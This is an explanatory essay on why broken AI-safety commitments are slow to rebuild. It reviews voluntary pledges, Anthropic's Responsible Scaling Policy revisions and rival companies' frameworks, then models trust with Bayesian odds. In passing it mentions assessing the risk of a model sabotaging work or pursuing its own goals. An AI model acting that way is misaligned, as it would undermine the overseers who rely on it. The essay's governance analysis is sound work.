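# Hysteresis in AI governance: why broken safety commitments are slow to rebuild

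## What does it mean to say that a broken commitment shows hysteresis?

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history, so that reversing the cause of a change does not by itself reverse the change. Physicists use the term for magnets, and economists use it for unemployment. In AI governance, it applies to safety promises. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test those models for dangers, guard them against theft and, in some cases, hold them back if they prove too risky. The law did not require most of these promises, and the companies have since weakened or dropped some. If a company drops a safety promise because a rival is catching up, and the rival then falls behind, the promise shows hysteresis if it does not come back or comes back only on harder terms.

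### Iron wire, thermostats and unemployment

The Scottish physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word "hysteresis" in 1881, from the Greek for lagging behind. He explained why he had needed it in *On effects of retentiveness in the magnetisation of iron and steel*, a note he sent from Tokyo in 1882. He had gradually loaded and unloaded a stretched iron wire while tracking its thermoelectric quality (roughly, how it turns differences of temperature into voltage). The readings during loading and unloading fell on two different curves, with "a wide area" between them, so the thermoelectric quality depended on more than the present load. Ewing then turned to magnetism. Iron in a magnetic field becomes magnetised, and some of the magnetism stays when the field returns to its starting value of zero. Removing it takes heat or a field in the opposite direction.

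A household thermostat has a simple loop of the same kind. Set to 20°C, it might switch the heater on when the room falls to 18°C and off when the room reaches 22°C. At 20°C the heater may be on or off, depending on which of those two temperatures the room reached last. A promise could work the same way. A company might drop a testing pledge when its lead over its nearest rival shrinks to three months, and take it up again only when the lead has grown to a year. At a lead of six months, whether the pledge is in force would depend on which of those two thresholds the lead reached last.

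Economists borrowed the term a century after Ewing. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) tried to explain why European unemployment rose in the 1970s and then stayed high. In the United Kingdom it peaked at 3.3% between 1945 and 1970, but was above 12% by 1986. They proposed that high unemployment can raise the "natural" rate of unemployment, the rate to which standard theory held that an economy returns. In their model, wage bargaining protects the people who still have jobs. A shock that puts people out of work shrinks that group, and the smaller group bargains for wages that suit its own members, so those who lost their jobs stay unemployed after the shock has passed.

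Blanchard and Summers also gave a strict definition. Suppose that each year's unemployment equals ρ times the previous year's, plus a new shock. After *n* years, a fraction ρⁿ of any shock remains. If ρ equals 1, the shock never fades, and this is hysteresis in the strict sense. If ρ is below 1, the shock eventually fades completely, though this may take a long time. For Britain over roughly a century, they estimated ρ at 0.93, at which half of a shock remains after nine or ten years. They called this hysteresis too, using the word "loosely" to mean very high dependence on the past. The standard error was 0.04, so the estimate was within two standard errors of 1, and it was hard to tell a very slow recovery from none even with a century of annual figures.

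### The promises AI companies have made

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges its maker to give or, by itself, to keep. The first large set in AI dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them. The companies would:

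- have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangers ("red-teaming");
- work toward sharing information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
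- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action". The companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, but no one was responsible for checking whether they did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) identify this lack of monitoring as the main flaw in the design. They also note that the promises survived the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI.

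A second set followed in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. "Frontier" models are those that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Sixteen companies signed at first, including China's Zhipu and France's Mistral. The text, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required more of them than the White House list had. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. One clause allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publishes the change and its reasons.

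A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. The UK government's *Emerging processes frontier AI safety* describes the basic steps, which are to set risk thresholds in advance, attach particular safeguards to each, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards are not in place. For example, a company might test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and require tighter security and limits on use before releasing one that could. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted twelve companies with a framework. Nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. All twelve provided for changing the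 framework later, and Anthropic has done so often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, beginning in September 2023.

Frameworks are no longer wholly voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish one and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has built frameworks into its code of practice for AI companies (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). But the company still writes the rules. A developer in California may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within thirty days of any material change.

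### Breach, revision and lapse

A breach is an act against a commitment that is still in force. A company that has promised a safety report with every major release commits a breach if it ships a major model without one. A revision changes the terms openly. In a lapse, the commitment expires or goes unfulfilled without anyone deciding to end it. A December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Seoul signatories that had yet to publish a framework. Four of them (Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) were among the original sixteen, and the deadline had passed ten months earlier. These are lapses unless the four privately decided not to publish. A lapse can also be innocent. The White House promises, for example, would have ended as their makers intended if Congress had passed a law covering the same ground.

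The distinction matters most to people who acted on the promise, such as a rival company that slowed its own releases because it believed the pledge, or a legislator who set aside a bill. By the time of a breach, they have already lost something by relying on the promise, and they now have a reason to doubt whatever else the company has promised. An open revision at least gives them notice, so the rival can speed up and the legislator can revive the bill. After a lapse, they may keep relying for months on a promise that nobody is keeping.

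Revisions and breaches also differ in how they are repaired. A company that has revised a promise can restore the old wording with another revision. A company that has breached a promise still has the wording but has lost trust, which is the willingness of others to rely on the company because they expect it to do what it said. Repeating the promise does little to restore that trust. So either the promise or the trust in it might fail to recover, and each could return without the other.

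In practice the categories are hard to separate, partly because companies do not always point out what they have changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu then checked the companies' own accounts of their revisions. For 30% of material changes, the account did not indicate even the type of commitment affected. The figure rises to 64% if the account must also give the direction or substance of the change. The lower figure is more reliable. Language models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and when other models recoded a sample, their codes often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but seldom on whether it had mentioned the change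 at all.

One of Zhu's examples is Google DeepMind's framework, which had set an alarm threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. A later version dropped the figure, while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Anyone could have found the change by comparing the two versions, but for a reader who relied on the announcement, the effect was much like that of a lapse.

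Breaches are also hard to establish because companies report on themselves. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House promises using only what the companies had published, so a zero could mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise without publicizing it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates accountability under the voluntary commitments as "failing", on the grounds that self-reporting is the only check.

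### The test

Whether a violated commitment shows hysteresis comes down to three questions.

1. Did the pressure behind the violation ease?
2. Did the commitment then return at its old strength?
3. If it returned, after how long, and on what extra conditions?

The first rules out an effect that persists only because its cause persists. Suppose a company weakened a promise because its competitors would not match it, and two years later they still will not. The promise would still be weak even if the company had no memory of the past. We cannot learn about the gap between a thermostat's two switching points from a heater running in a room at 15°C, because it would be running whatever had happened earlier. Ewing, too, would have had a single curve if he had never taken the load off the wire. A case in which the pressure never eased is therefore not evidence for or against hysteresis.

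This excludes much of the AI record. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* attributes the erosion of company commitments largely to competition, because when one lab lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. As long as that race continues, we would expect weak promises even without hysteresis.

The pressure also needs to be measured separately from the pledge. It would be circular to infer that competition had eased because a pledge was restored, or that it had not eased because the pledge was not restored. Blanchard and Summers faced the same problem with unemployment, and looked for possible causes that had persisted. British unemployment benefits showed no clear trend relative to earnings, and the mismatch between vacant jobs and jobless workers had hardly changed since the 1960s. However, productivity growth had slowed and taxes on labour had risen. They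 conceded that it was hard to tell from the unemployment series alone whether high unemployment had raised its own average level or something outside had done so. For AI companies, the separate measure might be the size of a rival's lead, or whether a government has withdrawn a threat.

Judging "old strength" in the second question requires comparing the commitment's old and new texts. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a bad result. By that standard, a promise that returns with "may" in place of "must" is only partly restored.

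But a changed text is not enough to show hysteresis, which is only one form of path dependence, the broader idea that earlier events limit or shape later outcomes. In 2024 the Seoul signatories affirmed nearly the whole 2023 White House list, from red-teaming to the labelling of AI-generated images, so the earlier choices shaped the later text. That was not hysteresis, because no commitment had failed to return after a pressure came and went. A company may also rewrite a framework because it has learned that its old tests measured the wrong thing. That change depends on history too, but there is no good reason to restore the old wording.

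The third question concerns recovery that is slow but complete. If a pledge returns in full, on its original terms, after two calm years, it has lagged, and a lag is not hysteresis on the strict definition. Extra conditions are better evidence of hysteresis than delay. If a company will renew its promise only when rivals sign too, or if a government that once took the company's word now insists on inspecting, then restoring the old circumstances was not enough, just as removing the magnetic field is not enough to demagnetise iron. Recovery is still possible under hysteresis. British unemployment, for example, stayed high from 1920 to 1940, fell during the Second World War, and then remained low until the 1960s.

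Hysteresis is hardest to identify when a broken pledge has not yet been restored. The pledge's absence is very weak evidence of hysteresis three months after the pressure eases, but strong evidence after ten years. The oldest frontier safety framework dates from September 2023, so no AI company has much more than three years of relevant history.

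## Which AI safety pledges have companies broken, weakened or withdrawn?

Since 2023, AI companies have not fulfilled some of their safety promises and have rewritten many more. Provable breaches are rarer, partly because most promises are vague and outsiders usually can't check whether companies have kept them.

### Compliance with the White House and Seoul promises

Wang and colleagues published the widest check on the White House promises in August 2025. They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

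The security score probably makes the companies look worse than they were, because a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences. The scores also cover only one point in time. Two years after the first promises, many companies could not point to public evidence that they had kept them, but we don't know whether these companies would have scored better or worse a year earlier.

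The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because a company has either published one or not. Twenty companies had signed by late 2025, and METR counted twelve frameworks, leaving eight signatories with none. The total was still twelve in March 2026, when *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted Anthropic and eleven others.

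A company can weaken its framework after publishing it. The most disputed example is the oldest framework.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each "AI Safety Level", or ASL, paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if, for example, access to it substantially raised the risk of misuse causing a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

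The central promise was a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models when safeguards fall short of a stated standard. Anthropic (2023) undertook to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), and also every three months. It would set the test thresholds slightly below the capability levels it was worried about. If a model reached a test threshold before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model had already passed the capability level of concern, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

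In a footnote, Anthropic said that other companies' models being just as dangerous would not justify relaxing a safety level, because doing so would invite a "race to the bottom". It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would consult governments first. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

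However, Anthropic's board could change the policy from the start, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental.

### A wider exception

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but a new footnote widened the exception. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered the safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and invest significantly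 in persuading the US government to regulate.

In 2023, Anthropic's example of a reason to relax its commitments was a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, but a year later a careless competitor was enough. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments had become conditional in principle, although few people seem to have read them that way.

With the same update, Anthropic disclosed the clearest breaches in its record. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists a few cases in which it had not met the letter of the policy's first version. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the promised safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully more dangerous. The breaches were trivial,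 but instead of returning to the old rules, Anthropic relaxed some of them, extending the testing interval from three months to six on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that a would-be bioweapon maker was more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal its weights. A forum post that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The resulting policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

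### What changed in version 3.0

That commitment ended on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divided the company's old promises into what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moved several demanding requirements into the recommendations. The company no longer promises to pause if it can't keep risks acceptably low, or to protect model weights from a hostile state's hackers. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

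Two weeks before that last change, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be sure. The requirement was therefore dropped at about the time it might have started to apply. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

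Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it added two kinds of document. The first is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers all its public models and some it uses only internally, and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must show a report to outside reviewers only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the higher research threshold, and redacts important information. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

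An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety, and delay if necessary.
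- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily delay.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the second version, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals failed to match them, whereas under the third it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might often lead to the same decision if Anthropic had perfect information about rivals, but it concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether one of its three scenarios applies. When in doubt, the old rule kept the strong safeguards, while the new one leaves them off. As with a thermostat that switches on and off at different temperatures, evidence about rivals that would have been good enough to keep the pause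 commitment in force in 2025 may not be good enough to trigger a delay now.

Anthropic has revised the text four more times. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the three scenarios, which it described as a clarification. This restored a pause as an option, but not as a commitment. Later that month it strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, however, it weakened a promise about staff access to Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, guarantees them only to a group of at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

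### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that AI safety is a collective action problem, in which no company can secure a good outcome alone. It says that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

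In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described what it had got wrong in 2023. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, other companies and governments would take it as a warning. In practice, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

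The upper levels of the old policy might also have been impossible to meet. The think tank RAND has described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the upper levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's intent.

Williams and Freund report a further reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. That gave Anthropic a motive not to declare it, and so to mislead the public about the danger. With less at stake under the new policy, the company should find it easier to be honest.

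The collective action problem is real and explains why a lone pause might not make the world safer, but it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic had to drop the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the 2024 exception already covered that situation, so the company could have kept the promise and used the exception if necessary. Williams and Freund thought that would be worse, because it would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. That is plausible, but the new policy doesn't remove the temptation. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to rivals, although it must now set out the comparison in a Risk Report.

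Anthropic's own account also contains evidence that binding requirements worked. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic intends the new Roadmap to exert the same pressure through ambitious but achievable goals. It is unclear whether missing a goal will embarrass the company as much as breaking a commitment would have.

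### Was it a breach?

Version 3.0 was a revision under the definitions used here. Anthropic published the new text, gave its reasons, and acted before reaching the levels at which it expected the old promise to become very hard to keep. Chief executive Dario Amodei and a unanimous board also approved the change, according to *TIME*'s report as summarized in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

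Many critics nevertheless call it a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the fullest case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which collects what Anthropic's staff had said about the policy over the years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would keep the company from backing out of its commitments later. Some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. When another critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

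Hubinger has since defended that reply, arguing that he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. His colleague Drake Thomas agreed that critics were reading too much into that exchange, but conceded that in 2023 and 2024 the policy's text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself among those at fault.

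The dispute matters because people may have relied on the stronger reading. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic's staff had used that reading to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. He also thought it had helped them promote voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disagreed about regulation, because he saw the voluntary promises as a way of getting similar rules into law. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it. Both sides agree that Karnofsky himself never described the policy as an unconditional promise to pause.

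Thomas also disclosed that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic issued version 2.2 with the "public commitment" still in its opening lines. This doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided on the change, and Mowshowitz was told that the board had approved the new version only "very recently". Still, insiders had much more notice of the revision than outsiders who relied on the promise.

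The most accurate description is that Anthropic revised its written policy and did not keep private assurances that some of its staff had given. People who had heard those assurances had good reason to feel that Anthropic had broken its word. Those who relied only on the text had less reason to complain, because it had always allowed amendments and, from 2024, contained the wide exception.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise for its own sake. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said that a company should still be held accountable for breaking its promises. Mowshowitz likewise preferred an open admission to a quiet violation later, but thought Anthropic should lose trust anyway. He proposed that the company say "intending" instead of "committed". He also credited it with holding its position in its conflict with the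 Pentagon, and had more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later.

Williams and Freund came to a milder view, though their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Everyone would also notice if Anthropic stopped work on a model, whereas a Risk Report that admits to serious danger and then justifies going ahead will attract much less attention. Chris Painter of METR similarly told *TIME* he worried that without a tripwire the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. On reflection, though, Williams and Freund, who had never thought a pause very likely, decided that honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep.

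They also wrote that some people "have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments", and that the company's chances of rebuilding that trust would depend on whether it follows through on the new policy. This describes the public reaction but doesn't measure it. The loudest critics are a poor guide to how much trust Anthropic lost, because several had little to begin with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. People who say they changed their minds are better evidence. One reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote that they had entirely given up taking Anthropic's statements at face value, but we don't know how many others did the same.

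### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic attracted the most criticism partly because it had promised the most. Its main competitors have retreated too, usually from weaker positions.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that the team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI did not announce that it was ending the promise, so on the public record this is a lapse, but it would be closer to a breach if managers privately decided to withhold the computing power.

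OpenAI openly changed its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. In April 2025 it added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had written a similar exception six months earlier, but its version could apply before a rival had released anything.

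In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published a list of uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it deleted the list rather than qualifying it, which made this an unusually complete revision. Two Google executives explained the new principles by pointing to a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win.

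In the same month, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a new version of its safety framework. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic took much the same position a year later and drew far more protest. Google DeepMind had less to retract because it had never promised as firmly to pause.

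Meta's framework, also from February 2025, took account of the alternatives available to attackers from the beginning. Meta would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk, which it defined by whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model that offered attackers only what they could get elsewhere might not reach that level. In 2023 Anthropic had explicitly refused to count rivals' models in this way.

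The AI Safety Index of July 2026, the most recent count, found that four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, gathers evidence on the leading companies and asks a panel of independent experts to grade them. The institute also organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and has since backed a ban on developing superintelligence. This campaigning could bias the grades, which rest on the panel's judgement. The finding about pause pledges is less open to bias because anyone can compare the old and new wording of a company's pledge, though people may disagree about when a qualification amounts to voiding it.

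The table classifies the main cases.

| Promise | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Eight of twenty had none by late 2025 | Lapse |
| OpenAI: 20% of its secured computing power for Superalignment | Team dissolved in May 2024, reportedly without receiving the share | Lapse, or breach if OpenAI privately decided to withhold it |
| Anthropic: test models every three months | One round finished three days late in 2024 | Breach (minor, self-reported) |
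| Anthropic: loosen safeguards only in an extreme emergency | Exception widened to cover careless rivals, October 2024 | Revision |
| Google: no AI for weapons or norm-breaking surveillance | Removed, February 2025 | Revision |
| Google DeepMind: safeguards in its framework | Some made dependent on other companies, February 2025 | Revision |
| OpenAI: safeguards in its framework | Clause allows adjustment if a rival releases a riskier system, April 2025 | Revision |
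| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall short | Replaced by narrower, conditional promises, February 2026 | Revision (critics call it a breach) |

Most of the known cases are revisions, partly because outsiders can see when a company edits a public document but usually can't tell when it skips an internal test. We know about Anthropic's late tests only because Anthropic disclosed them.

### Did one retreat cause the next?

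Companies that weaken their promises one after another may be copying each other or reacting separately to the same competition. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made their frameworks more conditional by April 2025, so neither was copying version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which came out ten months later.

They could have followed Anthropic's wider exception of October 2024. But all three companies could have taken the idea from METR. When METR first proposed such frameworks in 2023, it suggested that companies include some flexibility in case careful developers slowed down and careless ones rushed ahead. Because the escape clause was part of the original design, its appearance in several frameworks is weak evidence that the companies copied one another.

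The reasons the companies gave are also consistent with a shared competitive pressure. Kaplan spoke of competitors blazing ahead, and Google's executives spoke of a global competition. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in. Competition is also convenient to blame, so these statements aren't conclusive. But they are consistent with the order of events, and there is no comparable evidence of a company citing another's retreat as its reason.

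The best argument that companies copy each other when they weaken pledges is that they seem to have done so when making them. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and weaker policies can probably spread the same way. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports in return. A convincing case of copying would be a company that dropped a pledge soon after February 2026, pointed to Anthropic, and faced no new competition of its own. The AI Safety Index's count of four is not evidence of such a case because it doesn't show who influenced whom.

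The two explanations may become harder to separate, because companies have written their rivals' behaviour into their own rules. OpenAI's rules allow it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, so the promise no longer applies if even one of them cannot. Even if competition caused the first retreats, each retreat now adds to the pressure on other companies.

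The dropped pledges are not yet evidence of hysteresis, because nothing in this record suggests that the pressure has eased. Anthropic has promised that if it builds a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Under those conditions the pressure would have eased, so whether Anthropic delays would be the first real test of whether its pause commitment can be restored.

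## Why can one broken promise outweigh many kept ones?

If Anthropic restored its pause commitment, rivals and governments would still have to decide whether to believe the company. They would probably give its broken promises more weight than the ones it had kept. This may be partly a psychological bias, but a perfectly rational observer would do the same.

### What a single breach reveals

Suppose there are two kinds of AI company. Reliable companies keep 95% of their hard promises, meaning promises that require some sacrifice to keep, and unreliable companies keep 70%. A government can't see which kind a particular company is, but it starts out 90% confident that the company is reliable, and then the company breaks a promise.

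Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. Confidence of 90% that a company is reliable is odds of 9 to 1. Reliable companies break 5% of hard promises and unreliable ones break 30%, so one broken promise divides the odds by six, to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Each kept promise then multiplies the odds by 95/70, or about 1.36, so it takes six in a row to raise them sixfold, back to 9 to 1.

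The result changes if unreliable companies are nearly as good as reliable ones and keep 90% of their promises.

| | Unreliable companies keep 70% | Unreliable companies keep 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the breach | 9 to 1 (90%) | 9 to 1 (90%) |
| Effect of the breach | × 0.05/0.30 = 1/6 | × 0.05/0.10 = 1/2 |
| Odds after the breach | 1.5 to 1 (60%) | 4.5 to 1 (82%) |
| Effect of each kept promise | × 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.357 | × 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.056 |
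| Kept promises needed to return | 6 (1.357⁶ ≈ 6.2) | 13 (1.056¹³ ≈ 2.0) |

In the second case confidence falls less but takes longer to recover, because both kinds of company keep nearly all their promises, so a kept promise is very weak evidence of reliability. A breach outweighs a kept promise for the same reason. If unreliable companies kept only 5% of their promises, one kept promise would multiply the odds that a company is reliable by 19, exactly cancelling a breach.

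Keeping promises that every company keeps, or that nobody can check, would not help a company rebuild trust. If it faced one hard, checkable test every six months, passing six would take three years, almost as long as frontier safety frameworks have existed.

This recovery is slow, but it isn't hysteresis, because the government's confidence depends only on how many promises the company has kept and broken. Enough kept promises will always cancel a breach.

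### When distrust cuts off the evidence

The calculation assumes that the government continues to see whether the company keeps its promises. Suppose instead that the government deals with the company only while it is at least 80% confident in it, and otherwise learns nothing about it. In the first case, confidence drops to 60%, the dealings end, and confidence stays at 60% however reliable the company is. Six kept promises would have repaired this breach, but the government never sees them. In the second case, confidence drops only to 82%, so the dealings continue and trust recovers after thirteen kept promises.

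That is hysteresis. The company can't win back trust by behaving as it did before, because the government is no longer watching. New evidence would have to come from somewhere else. For example, if the government learned that the company had kept four hard promises to another country, its confidence would rise to 84% and dealings could resume.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this mechanism the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People who underrate a partner stay away, so they never discover their mistake as they would if they had overrated the partner and kept dealing with it. Denrell and March offered this as an alternative explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change.

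Distrust often reduces dealings without ending them. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that this still produces a bias, though a milder one. In one example, a learner twice tries an option whose payoffs vary around a true average of zero. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. An initial average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 after the ten extra tries, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after the single extra try. Overall, 59% of learners end up underrating the option, even though they simply averaged the payoffs they saw.

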